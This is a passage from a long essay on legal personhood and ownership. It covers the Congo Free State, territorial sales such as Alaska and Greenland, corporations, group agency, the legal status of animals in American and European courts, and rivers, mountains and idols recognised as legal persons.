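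Leopold ran the country much as an owner runs an estate. An 1885 decree claimed all "vacant" land for the state, and his officials came to treat nearly everything outside villages and cultivated plots as vacant, including the forests where people hunted and gathered. In the 1890s he set aside a large area as a crown domain whose profits he controlled. Officials and company agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber, took women hostage until the men delivered it, and had soldiers shoot or mutilate people in villages that fell short. Historians' estimates of the population loss range from around a million to ten million or more. They differ so widely partly because nobody took a proper census until the 1920s.

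In a will of 1889, Leopold left his rights over the Congo to Belgium, as Attalus had supposedly left Pergamum to Rome. After an international campaign against the atrocities there, Belgium annexed the country in 1908, while Leopold was still alive and without asking the Congolese. It took over some 110 million francs of debt and promised 45.5 million for the king's building projects, plus a further 50 million as a mark of gratitude for his sacrifices.

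Leopold had many of the features of ownership on Honoré's list. He managed the Congo Free State, took its income, could leave it to an heir, and gave it up for something close to a price. Yet it was also a legal person, since it signed treaties and other governments recognised it. A strict lawyer would say that Leopold owned the land and the revenues but only held the office of sovereign. In 1906 the Belgian law professor Félicien Cattier described the Free State as hardly a state at all and more of a financial enterprise.

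The Congo Free State's legal personality did nothing for the people who lived there. Other governments recognised the organisation through which Leopold ruled as a legal person, and its rights in international law helped to keep outsiders from interfering. The Free State was never a state in Kant's sense, because it was not a society with the right to command itself.

### From Alaska to Greenland

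Buying territory is different from buying a state. When Russia sold Alaska to the United States for $7.2 million in 1867, Russia remained the same state with less land. The treaty transferred the right to govern, public buildings and vacant land, but left private houses to their owners. Settlers could go back to Russia within three years or stay and become Americans. The treaty excluded what it called "uncivilized native tribes" from citizenship, and the two governments did not consult them. The Tlingit objected that Russia had sold land it did not own, and in 1968 an American court awarded them and the Haida about $7.5 million for land the United States had taken.

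The main legal change since then is the right of self-determination. The United Nations Charter mentioned it in 1945, the General Assembly made it the basis of decolonisation in 1960, and the two human rights covenants of 1966 begin by giving it to "all peoples". In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had acted unlawfully when it split the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before independence, because the split was not based on the free and genuine will of the people concerned. A government can still cede territory by treaty, even for money, but it can no longer lawfully dispose of a people's country without their consent.

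Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with about 57,000 inhabitants. Shortly before returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revived his proposal to buy it and declined to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened to impose tariffs on eight European countries until they agreed to a sale. A few days later he ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat, citing the framework of a deal he had discussed with the head of NATO.

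Denmark's government could not simply have sold Greenland, because a 2009 Danish law on the island's self-government recognises the Greenlanders as a people with the right of self-determination. American officials seem to have understood that the decision lay with the Greenlanders, because Reuters reported in January 2026 that they had discussed paying each Greenlander between $10,000 and $100,000 to win them over. Such a payment would be a bribe or an inducement, depending on one's view, but not a price paid to an owner. Greenland can sell fish and mining licences, and the United States already runs a military base there under a 1951 agreement. However, Greenland cannot sell land to a private buyer, because people there own their houses but only have a right to use the plots underneath.

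In Article 11 of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, the parties promised not to recognise territory gained by force, and they counted "threatening diplomatic representations" as force. The United States is a party but Denmark is not, so Denmark cannot invoke the clause directly. The United Nations Charter, however, forbids both countries from threatening or using military force against each other. States can break these rules, as Russia did when it seized Crimea in 2014, but under them a state and its people cannot be owned. The high seas cannot be owned either, but states adopted that rule to keep the water open to everyone, whereas self-determination rests on a claim the inhabitants have against everybody else.

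### A person with shareholders

A business corporation is also a legal person that is not human, but people buy and sell corporations. If a company is both a person and something its shareholders own, then the claim that nothing can be both a person and a thing is false.

The economist Katsuhito Iwai thinks a corporation is both a person and a thing. The owner of a family grocery owns the apples on the shelf and may eat one, but a shareholder in a supermarket chain who does the same is shoplifting. In *Persons, Things and Corporations*, Iwai (1997) explains that the family owns its goods directly, while the supermarket chain involves two ownership relations: shareholders own the corporation as a thing, and the corporation, as a person, owns the apples.

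A company's shareholders do not own its property. An Irish landowner called Macaura sold the timber on his estate to a company whose shares he and his nominees held, but insured the timber in his own name. After the timber burned, the House of Lords ruled in 1925 that he could not claim on the policy, because the company owned the timber.

Iwai used this structure to settle an old dispute over whether a corporation is only a name for its shareholders' dealings or a real entity. Each view can be right about some companies. If one investor holds most of the shares, the company is mainly a thing under that investor's control. If a group of firms hold so many of one another's shares that no outsider can take control, as was common in Japan, each of them is mainly a person. *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai, 2025) cites a 1991 survey that found a similar split among managers. American and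 British managers thought a company belonged to its shareholders alone, while Japanese, German and French managers tended to think it belonged to everyone with a stake in it.

The standard objection is that shareholders own shares and nobody owns the company. The legal scholar Lynn Stout argued for this in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), and English courts have held the same view. During the Second World War the British government compulsorily bought every share in the aircraft maker Short Brothers. The shareholders argued that the government was getting the entire business and should pay what the business was worth, which was more than the combined market price of the shares. They lost, and one of the judges explained that shareholders "are not, in the eye of the law, part owners of the undertaking".

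If Stout is right, a share is a thing and a company is a person, and neither is both. This view fits someone with a hundred shares in a large bank, who cannot enter the vault or direct the staff. It is less convincing for a sole shareholder, who can appoint the directors, sell the company, or wind it up and keep what remains after its creditors are paid. Those powers cover several items on Honoré's list, including the power to destroy. Kurki accepts that a corporation can be both, a thing in relation to its owners and a person in relation to its clients, though he notes that people can buy and sell corporations but cannot literally steal them. If ownership is a bundle of rights that comes in degrees, a wholly owned subsidiary is so close to property that denying it is property seems to be a disagreement about words.

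Other legal persons have no owner on any view. A charitable foundation has no shareholders, and some lawyers have proposed companies without members as a vehicle for AI systems. States have no owners either. Several Caribbean governments sell citizenship to investors, but buyers cannot resell it, and no number of passports would give them a controlling interest in the state.

### Whether a group can be an agent

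Lawyers can call a state or a company a person without settling whether it really is one. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that differ from those of their members. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to send troops on a mission, and they agree to do so only if the mission is both lawful and affordable.

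| | Lawful? | Affordable? | Send troops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. Most ministers think the mission lawful, most think it affordable, and most oppose it. List and Pettit had earlier proved more generally that no procedure that gives all members an equal say and handles every question in the same way can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions, whatever the members think. To be consistent, a cabinet must therefore sometimes overrule its own majority. If it votes only on the two reasons and derives its decision from the results, it sends the troops although two of the three ministers oppose sending them.

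A sceptic can reply that "the cabinet decided" is shorthand for three people following a rule. List and Pettit agree that nothing happens in a group apart from what its members do. They still think it is worth talking of the cabinet's own judgement, because anyone who predicted its decision by counting the ministers for and against would get it wrong. The example seems to establish agency in that limited sense, but it doesn't show that the cabinet feels anything or can be better or worse off.

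Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, wrote in 1999 that "states are people too". In a 2004 article, *The State as Person in International Theory*, he asked whether a state has intentions, whether it is a kind of organism, and whether it is conscious. He was most confident that states have intentions and least confident that they are conscious. Colin Wight objected that only human beings act, although they do so from positions that the state gives them. Patrick Jackson thought it more useful to study how people come to speak and act in a state's name than to ask what the state really is.

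Consciousness is the part of Wendt's question that bears most on whether a state could be a moral person. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. As a whole, it takes in information, monitors itself and responds to threats. Materialists count these abilities as signs of consciousness in animals, and would count them in aliens too, even very strange ones. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the premises. Still, it is hard to say what the United States lacks without appealing to features whose relevance to consciousness is disputed, such as being a single body.

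Most philosophers who write about the rights of states derive them from the interests of human beings. List and Pettit, for example, conclude that a group should have only the rights that serve individuals. Hegel is the best-known dissenter, since he called the state an end in itself. The breakup of Czechoslovakia tests his view. Its politicians dissolved it peacefully at the close of 1992 without a referendum, although polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep it. Many Czechs and Slovaks could fairly complain that they were not allowed to vote. If Hegel was right, Czechoslovakia itself was also wronged, and would have been even if every citizen had voted to dissolve it. That is difficult to believe, and if it is false, a state is neither a moral person nor anyone's property.

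## Animals: property that may not be treated at will

Most domestic animals have owners. Someone can buy a dog, breed from it, leave it to a niece and call the police if a neighbour steals it. A farmer can pledge a herd of cows as security for a loan. A stray has no owner if the last one abandoned it, but whoever takes it in can usually become its owner. Domestic animals therefore fit the claim that every thing has or could have an owner. But owners may not treat them however they like, since a man who tortures his own dog commits a crime.

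The limit on owners was narrow at first. An 1829 New York statute made it a misdemeanour to maliciously kill or maim a horse, cow or sheep that belonged to someone else. It was also a misdemeanour to cruelly beat or torture such an animal, whoever owned it. Owners could therefore be punished for cruelty to their own animals, but they were still free to kill them.

Owners can still have healthy animals killed. A pig farmer may not let a pig starve, but he may send it to slaughter, whereas the owner of a listed building may not knock it down. American law also leaves large gaps in the protection against suffering. The federal Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food, or rats and mice bred for research, and many states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. The claim that owners may treat their property as they like is therefore false even of a pig, though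 the law leaves the farmer a lot of freedom.

### Foxes, nightingales and eagle feathers

Wild animals usually start out unowned and become the property of whoever catches them, as Gaius had taught. The best-known American case is *Pierson v. Post*. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across an uninhabited beach on Long Island when Jesse Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won at trial, but New York's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1805. The majority held that a hunter does not own a wild animal merely because he is chasing it, and that he has to catch it, wound it mortally or trap it so that it cannot escape. The dissenting judge would have given the fox to Post, reasoning that nobody would hunt foxes with hounds if a bystander could take the fox at the last moment. Both sides agreed that the fox had belonged to nobody while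 it was running free.

Under the German Civil Code, nobody becomes the owner of an ownerless thing by taking it if a statute forbids taking it. Someone who catches a wild nightingale in Germany, where the species is protected, therefore has the bird but does not own it. Unless the authorities grant an exemption, a wild nightingale is unownable under current rules, much like the high seas, so unlike a dog it is a counterexample to the ownership claim.

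Some governments say that they own wildlife. In *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* (2022), New York's chief judge, DiFiore, cited a statute under which the state owns all fish and wildlife that private owners do not lawfully hold. If this is full ownership, every wild deer in New York has an owner. But in *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979), the US Supreme Court called state ownership of wildlife a legal fiction expressing the state's power to regulate hunting and fishing. A driver who hits a deer usually cannot make the state pay for the damage to her car, though she might be able to make a farmer pay if she hit his escaped cow.

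People who lawfully own part of a protected animal can still lack some of an owner's usual powers. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders owned artefacts made with eagle feathers collected before Congress protected the birds. The traders could keep the artefacts, give them away or charge visitors to see them, but could not sell them. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken their property, because they had lost only one right from the bundle of rights that makes up ownership.

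### Civil codes in which animals are not things

Legislators in several European countries have rewritten their civil codes so that animals are no longer simply things.

| Country and clause | In force since | Description of animals | Rules that apply to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, section 285a | 1988 | Not things; special laws protect them | The rules on things, unless other rules differ |
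| Germany, section 90a | 1990 | Not things; special laws protect them | The rules on things, with the necessary changes, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Switzerland, Article 641a | 2003 | Not things | The rules on things, unless there are special rules for animals |
| France, Article 515-14 | 2015 | Living beings with feeling | The rules on property, subject to the laws that protect animals |
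| Spain, Article 333 bis | 2022 | Living beings with feeling | The rules on property, as far as they suit the animal's nature and the laws that protect it |

None of these countries made animals persons, so the legislatures of Austria, Germany and Switzerland seem to have declared that some beings are neither persons nor things. But under the rules in the last column, the law still treats animals as things in most respects.

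Suppose Anna sells Ben a horse in Germany. Under the German Civil Code, people transfer ownership of a movable thing by agreeing on the transfer and handing the thing over. A horse is not legally a thing, but the last sentence of section 90a extends the rule to animals. Ben therefore becomes the horse's owner just as he would become the owner of a bicycle, and he has a buyer's usual remedies if the horse turns out to be lame.

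Theft was a harder problem because German criminal law defines it as taking another person's movable "thing", and judges may not extend a criminal offence by analogy. German lawyers solved this by holding that "thing" has a wider meaning in the criminal code, where it still includes dogs.

A leading commentary on the German code, long known as the Palandt, dismissed section 90a as sentimental declamation without real legal content. That description fits the section but not the rest of the 1990 reform, which barred creditors from seizing most pets. The reform also stopped people who injure an animal from refusing to pay the vet merely because the treatment costs far more than the animal is worth, though they can still refuse to pay €2,000 to repair a €50 chair.

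In France, the highest civil court took a similar view of Delgado, a bichon frisé that a breeder had sold with cataracts. The breeder offered the buyer another dog, but in December 2015 the court upheld an award for the cost of treatment instead. It reasoned that Delgado was a living being, unique and irreplaceable, whose owner kept him for affection. Kant thought that being irreplaceable was the mark of a person, so in this respect the judges treated Delgado like one, although they were applying the consumer law on defective goods.

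When a pet's co-owners split up and cannot agree who will keep it, a Swiss judge must consider the animal's welfare and give sole ownership to whichever of them can offer it the better home. Animals cannot inherit under Swiss law, although Leibniz thought a horse could inherit a bridle. If someone tries to leave money to a cat, the law treats the gift as a duty to look after the cat.

Spain made the largest practical changes. Under Article 94 bis of its code, a divorce judge decides who will look after a pet, when the other spouse may see it and how they will share the costs. The judge must consider the family's interests and the animal's welfare, and can let the pet live with the spouse who doesn't own it. In October 2021, before the reform took effect, a Madrid judge made a separated couple jointly responsible for their dog Panda, who was to spend alternate months with each of them.

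The Spanish reform also stops creditors from seizing pets and lets an owner claim damages for distress if someone kills one. Judges deciding on joint custody of children must take into account whether a parent has abused or threatened animals to control the family. But these rules are mostly about pets. Article 333 of the code still allows people to acquire animals as property within the limits of the law, and a Spanish farmer can sell and slaughter his pigs as before.

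New York's divorce courts may now consider the best interests of a pet, as DiFiore mentions. The rule is like Spain's, but New York adopted it without declaring that animals are not things. The practical effect seems to come from specific rules on custody, vets' bills and creditors, which a legislature can pass whether or not the law still calls animals things.

### Elephants and chimpanzees in American courts

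The American Nonhuman Rights Project has spent more than a decade trying to win rights for animals through habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. Its best-known case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo. According to Harvard Law School's *The court simply refused to extend to Happy the elephant the opportunity*, she was captured in Thailand as a baby and was the first elephant to pass a test of recognising herself in a mirror.

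The group did not accuse the zoo of cruelty or breaking any regulation. It submitted statements in which elephant experts said that elephants are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own behaviour rather than simply react. It argued that denying Happy liberty merely because of her species conflicted with the common law's commitment to equality (Wills 2022, *Case Commentary*). The group asked for her transfer to a sanctuary, because she could not live safely on the streets of New York or in the wild. The zoo's chief vet replied that she was healthy and that moving her would put her at risk.

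New York's highest court rejected the petition in June 2022 by five votes to two. DiFiore, writing for the majority, gave several reasons:

- Habeas corpus protects human beings because they are human, however intelligent or autonomous an animal may be.
- Legal persons can usually bear duties as well as hold rights, and animals cannot bear duties.
- The writ leads to release from unlawful detention, but the group wanted to move Happy from one lawful confinement to another.
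- A ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and judges would have no clear way to decide which species qualified.

The argument from duties is the weakest of these. Kurki notes that a New York court used it against a chimpanzee in 2014, and that it would also stop infants from being legal persons. DiFiore answered that humans as a species can bear duties. It is not obvious why a baby should have rights because of what other humans can do when an elephant's own abilities give it none.

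Judge Rowan Wilson, in the longer of the two dissents, thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a person. Courts had used the writ to free people whom the law classed as property, so being property could not rule out its use. He also argued that animals already have rights. For example, federal law forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, and he thought that this duty gives the eagles a corresponding right. He would have sent the case back for a trial judge to weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her, and he accepted that she might lose. In the other dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage" and called the majority's reasoning circular, because it came down to saying that humans have the right to liberty because they are human.

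Wilson also pointed out that the judges in *Pierson v. Post* twice mentioned the "natural liberty" of wild animals. This is poor support for a right, because in that case the phrase meant only that nobody had caught the fox yet, and Pierson became its owner by ending that liberty.

DiFiore had a better point about where to draw the line, asking about dogs and about the cows, pigs and chickens that farmers confine much more tightly than Happy. Wilson's test of weighing one interest against another gives little guidance on these animals. But the tighter confinement of pigs might equally be a reason to worry about them.

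In the majority opinion, DiFiore ruled that animals are not persons for the purpose of habeas corpus. But she conceded that the law already recognises that they are not the equivalent of "things" or "objects" either, and listed statutes that protect them. If both statements are literally true, Happy belongs to a third category. But DiFiore also warned against disrupting property rights in animals, so by "thing" she cannot have meant something that people can own. She seems to have meant something that its owner need not treat with care. In a footnote, she denied that protective statutes give animals a right to liberty.

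The Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) concerned five elderly African elephants, Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo. The trial judge had to assume that the group's factual claims were true, so he accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The Supreme Court still ruled against them by six votes to none, with one justice not taking part. Colorado's habeas corpus statute covers any "person", which the court held means a human being. This is narrower than the general definition the court had just quoted, which includes corporations, trusts and any "other legal entity". The narrower reading probably made no difference to the elephants, because they would count as a legal entity only if the law already recognised them as one.

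The Nonhuman Rights Project has continued to lose. *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case*, on the blog of the American law firm Duane Morris, reports that the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against seven chimpanzees in October 2025, and that the courts had not required the zoo to respond. In January 2026 a Pittsburgh judge issued what Holt (2026), in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania’s First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, calls a historic ruling for five elephants. It required the zoo to justify keeping them, but only if the zoo's motion to dismiss the case failed. The motion succeeded on 12 February, and the group announced an appeal the same day (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2026). The appeal goes to the Pennsylvania Superior Court (Species Unite, *Pittsburgh Zoo elephant case will head to Pennsylvania Superior Court*).

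### Estrellita the woolly monkey

Ecuador's highest court, the Constitutional Court, has gone further than any court in the United States. Its *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022) concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived with a librarian, Ana Beatriz Burbano Proaño, from the age of one month. After 18 years, environmental officials seized Estrellita because Burbano had no licence, and sent her to a zoo. A vet there found her underweight, with worn teeth. She died within a month, and the vet blamed lung and kidney disease that had developed over years. Two months later, Burbano petitioned for habeas corpus and asked for Estrellita's return.

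The court used the case to decide whether the rights that Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives to nature also belong to a single wild animal. It reasoned that nature is an end in itself, not only a means to others' ends, and that the law protects it at every level, from the biosphere to a single organism. According to Inside Climate News' *Ecuador’s High Court Rules That Wild Animals Have Legal Rights*, the judges held by seven votes to two that wild animals have rights to exist, to develop their instincts and to be free from disproportionate cruelty, fear and distress. Harvard Law School's *Constitutional Court of Ecuador Recognizes Animal Rights in Landmark Ruling* (2022) explains that the court also required new legislation on animal rights.

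Pallotta reports in *Ecuador’s Constitutional Court Rules Wild Animals Are Subjects of Legal Rights* that the court found officials had violated Estrellita's rights in the way they seized her and moved her to the zoo. The court also found violations in her capture and in her life as a pet, although the people who kept her loved her.

The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's words about ends and means are close to Kant's formula for persons, but the rights it recognized are much weaker than a person's. The court wrote, as quoted in the Cuenca Dispatch, that animals' rights "cannot be equated" with those of human beings. It allowed people to use nature to meet their needs if they do as little harm as possible and the benefit is important enough. It tied rights to the species, so only migratory animals have a right to their migration routes, and it held that a predator does not violate the rights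 of its prey. Its reasoning also depends on Estrellita being part of wild nature, so it is less useful for protecting a dairy cow.

Courts elsewhere have sometimes freed individual animals. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee, and sent her from a zoo in Mendoza to a sanctuary in Brazil. Species Unite lists similar wins for Sandra, an orangutan in Buenos Aires, and Chucho, a Colombian bear, but Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled against Chucho in 2020. Wilson's dissent relied on a 2014 judgment in which India's Supreme Court extended constitutional protection to animals. In 2023 a larger bench of the same court declined to extend the constitutional right to life to bulls.

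### Duties about animals and duties to them

In his *Anthropology*, Kant classed irrational animals among the things that people may dispose of as they please. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he nevertheless set limits. People may kill animals if they do it quickly, and may make them work, though not beyond their strength. They should not perform agonising experiments on them out of mere curiosity, and they should even be grateful to an old horse or dog for its service. Kant held that people owe these duties to themselves, not to the animals, because cruelty dulls the sympathy that people need to treat one another well.

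On this view, the limits on a dog's owner exist for the sake of human beings, like the limits on the owner of a listed building. But if beating a dog is wrong only because it makes people callous, then the awkward consequence is that someone who beats a dog without becoming callous does nothing wrong. It is also hard to explain why cruelty to dogs should harden people towards humans when smashing plates does not, unless the dog's pain matters in something like the way human pain does.

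Christine Korsgaard, who filed a brief in support of Happy, draws a different conclusion from Kant's own premises. In *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law* (2013) she argues that animals are neither persons nor things. They are not persons in Kant's sense, because they cannot reflect on their reasons for acting or join in making laws. But they are not things either, because events can be good or bad for them in a way that nothing can be for a banana.

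Korsgaard starts from what people do when they choose something for themselves. A woman who wants to be free of toothache treats her relief as worth pursuing and expects other people to take it seriously. Kant thought that in doing so she claims value for herself as a rational being. Korsgaard replies that the toothache matters because it is bad for the woman, not because she is rational. Things can also be bad for a dog, so if the woman thinks her own good counts for that reason, she should think the dog's counts too.

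A Kantian can resist the step from toothache to dogs. Perhaps respect is owed to the woman's authority to decide which of her desires to act on, which a dog lacks. This fits some choices, such as which career to follow. It is less convincing for pain, because people expect others to relieve a baby's pain even though the baby has never decided anything.

In Kant's theory of property, people originally possess the earth in common because they all have to live somewhere on it. Korsgaard also argues that other animals have to live somewhere too, so humans cannot simply assume that the earth and everything on it is theirs to divide up. If she is right, treating animals as things to be owned was a mistake from the beginning.

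### Ending ownership or changing it

The American law professor Gary Francione thinks that cruelty laws do little to protect animals because people own them. In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), he argues that these laws forbid "unnecessary" suffering, but judges ask only what is necessary for the use the owner has chosen. Castrating a calf without an anaesthetic counts as necessary if that is how farmers produce beef, while burning the same calf for fun does not, because it wastes the calf. Francione concludes that animals first need the right not to be property, and that people should stop breeding domestic animals.

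The exemptions for customary farming fit Francione's account, but the European Union's ban on barren battery cages, which took full effect in 2012, fits it badly because it raised farmers' costs and outlawed the standard way to keep hens. Francione could point out that the hens still go to slaughter. Britain banned fur farming in 2000. *Legal Personhood: New Directions*, a post on the blog The Normative Animal, cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's more general point that ownership need not include a right to inflict suffering. But Sunstein also thought that calling animals property may lead people to take their interests less seriously.

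David Favre, another American law professor, would keep animals as property but change what owning them involves. In *Living Property* (2010) he proposes a new category of property alongside land, movable goods and intellectual property. It would cover animals with an interest in their own wellbeing, starting with vertebrates. They would have rights to be properly owned, to be cared for, to have enough space, and to be free from harm and from certain uses. They could also own property and sue people who injured them, with a human acting for them.

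A dog in a city probably needs someone responsible for it, so a right to be owned is less odd than it sounds. Trusts already work similarly. In New York, as DiFiore mentions, an owner can set up a trust for a pet's care. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million for her Maltese, Trouble, and a judge cut it to $2 million in 2008. Trouble benefited from the money and was still property. If Favre's scheme is coherent, something can have both an owner and many of a person's rights, which counts against the claim that nothing is both a person and a thing.

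The Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski prefers a third category, which he calls non-personal subjects of law. Its members would have a single right, to have their interests taken into account. *Legal Personhood: New Directions* objects that this is very vague. Nobody knows how much weight the interests would get, and a slaughterhouse manager might claim to have taken a cow's interests into account before killing it. Pietrzykowski thinks the vagueness is an advantage because it lets the law change as people's attitudes do, and he thinks a more ambitious proposal would provoke a backlash. He may be right about the politics, but the proposal would then protect a cow only as much as people already wanted to protect it.

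Kurki thinks that part of this argument rests on a confusion about words. Steven Wise, who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, argued that animals cannot currently hold rights because they are legal things. This doesn't follow if a "thing" is something people can own. On the interest theory, animals already hold some rights, as Wilson also argued in Happy's case. Kurki's view makes the first right easier to get than Wise supposed, but also less valuable, since a pig can have a right not to starve and still be slaughtered.

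### Only limits on owners?

A defender of the person/thing dichotomy can accept almost every law described here and still deny that any of them creates a new category. Welfare law restricts the owners of pigs much as planning law restricts the owners of listed buildings, and everyone still regards listed buildings as things. On this view, a statute declaring that animals are not things expresses respect for them but does not change their legal category.

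This seems right about the ownership of pets and livestock. A German who buys a horse owns it, even though section 90a says animals are not things. The comparison with buildings is weaker when the law limits an owner for the animal's own sake. For example, a Swiss judge choosing between two homes for a cat considers which would be better for the cat.

The defender can reply that a cat with a few rights is still a thing, because people can own it. But then the distinction between persons and things would no longer separate those who have rights from those who have none, and that was the main reason to care whether an animal was a person or a thing.

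Estrellita is harder to classify, because she had no lawful owner whose powers the law could limit, and the court that recognised her rights did not give her the same status as human beings.

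## Rivers, mountains and temple idols recognised as legal persons

Some legislatures and courts have declared rivers, mountains and religious statues to be legal persons, a status that American courts have refused to elephants. On 20 March 2017, a New Zealand law making the Whanganui River a legal person received royal assent, and a court in northern India declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons. Indian courts had treated Hindu idols as persons long before that. Most scientists would say that none of these can feel anything, so the case for making them persons has to differ from the case for animals.

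### The Whanganui River

The Whanganui River runs for about 290 km from the volcanoes of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. Māori who live along it regard it as an ancestor. Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for the Whanganui iwi (tribe), quoted their saying "I am the river and the river is me" to the Whanganui Chronicle. He said the iwi had always viewed the river's bed, banks, water, fish and plants as a single living being.

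British settlers brought a land law that treats a river's bed, water and fish separately. The iwi went to court over the riverbed in 1938 and finally lost in 1962. According to New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, their grievances against the Crown (the New Zealand state) included how it gained control of the river and the diversion of the headwaters for hydroelectric power.

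The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled these claims. It recognises Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", made up of the river from the mountains to the sea and all its physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities that entails. The Crown also paid $80 million in redress and promised a $30 million fund for the river's health, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*.

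Two people speak for the river, jointly holding an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one of them and the Crown nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests, and they are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. A separate group of up to 17 people, representing iwi, councils, tourism, farming and other interests, writes a strategy for the river. Genesis Energy, the company that diverts the headwaters, appoints one member of this group.

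The Whanganui Chronicle concluded that "in effect the river owns itself", which is partly true. The Act gave Te Awa Tupua the Crown-owned parts of the bed in fee simple, the fullest form of land ownership in New Zealand. Te Pou Tupua may not sell or mortgage this land but may lease it for less than 35 years. Private owners kept their stretches of the bed and can hand them over if they and Te Pou Tupua agree in writing.

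The Act defines the bed to include the space that the water occupies, so Te Awa Tupua owns that space but not the water passing through it. A company that wants to take, dam or divert the water needs a permit from the council. It does not need the consent of Te Pou Tupua, though the council may treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party. Existing permits stayed in force, including those that let Genesis divert the headwaters until 2039. New Zealand governments have long held that nobody owns flowing water, much as Justinian did. Many Māori disagree, and the Act did not resolve the dispute.

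Taken literally, the Act is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing is both a person and a thing. If the bed is part of an indivisible legal person, a farmer who owns a stretch of it owns part of a person. On a less literal reading, Te Awa Tupua is an organisation that holds land for the river's benefit, like a charitable foundation, and the farmer owns a stretch of the bed that it doesn't hold. The tax rules fit the second reading better because they treat Te Awa Tupua and the office of Te Pou Tupua as the same person.

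### Te Urewera and Taranaki Maunga

New Zealand had already granted legal personality to land. Te Urewera is a forested, mountainous region that the Tūhoe people regard as a living ancestor. The Crown had made it a national park, and Tūhoe wanted it back. In 2010 the prime minister, John Key, ruled out giving them ownership. Under a 2014 compromise, neither side owns Te Urewera, which instead "holds title to itself" (barnoldlaw, 2017, *Whanganui Personhood*).

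Taranaki Maunga is a volcano on the west coast, in a district where the Crown confiscated Māori land in 1865. A 1978 statute returned the mountain to Māori, who gave it to the nation at the same time. In 2025 Parliament made the mountain and the peaks around it a legal person called Te Kāhui Tupua.

| | Who owns the land | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera (2014) | Te Urewera owns the former national park | A board with six members chosen by Tūhoe and three by the Crown |
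| Whanganui River (2017) | Te Awa Tupua owns the parts of the bed that the Crown owned, and other owners keep theirs | One person nominated by iwi and one by the Crown |
| Taranaki Maunga (2025) | Te Kāhui Tupua owns the Crown's former land in the national park | Four members chosen by iwi and four by the conservation minister |

Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* explains that legal personality is meant to let iwi protect their ancestors. It also let the Crown give up its title without handing the land to Māori, so people who had asked for their land back might reasonably complain that they got seats on a board instead.

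### A household god in Calcutta

Under Indian law, a consecrated Hindu idol can own property through a human manager, called a shebait. The leading case, *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), began as a family quarrel about where an idol should be kept.

Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta, consecrated the idol in his house before he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son dedicated a building to it, by a deed that forbade his heirs to move the idol unless they gave it another building worth at least as much. The heirs later took year-long turns running the worship. When Pramatha's turn came in 1917, he wanted to take the idol to his own house, as he had done before, but Pradyumna objected that the deed did not allow it.

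In the Calcutta High Court, one of the lawyers argued that the idols had been the adopted son's personal property. When the judges pressed him, he said that the son could have thrown them into the river if he liked. The High Court rejected this free-use claim, as did the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India. The Privy Council refused to treat a family idol as "a mere moveable chattel". It held that the idol was a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued, and that the shebait had powers like those of someone who manages an infant heir's estate. The 1888 deed had treated the idol as an owner by giving it property.

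The judges then held that "the will of the idol" about where to live must be respected, and that the shebait expresses it. This gives the shebait a good deal of freedom, since nobody can check whether the shebait has expressed that will correctly. The judges noticed the problem in this case, because the people claiming to speak for the idol were quarrelling. They sent the case back so that the High Court could appoint a disinterested person to represent the idol, and bring in the women of the family, whom the men had shut out of managing the worship.

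Before its consecration, an idol is a piece of stone or metal that a sculptor can sell, and afterwards it is a legal person. This is compatible with the division of everything into persons and property, because the idol is never both at once.

### The Ganges and the Yamuna

The Indian ruling of March 2017 came out of a lawsuit in which a local resident complained that two state governments had failed to set up a Ganga Management Board, according to InforMEA's *Mohd Salim v. State of Uttarakhand & others* (2017). The judges went well beyond ordering the governments to create the board and recognised the rivers as legal persons. They cited a Supreme Court decision that an idol can hold property, according to SCC Online, and reasoned that the rivers needed the same recognition to protect the faith of society.

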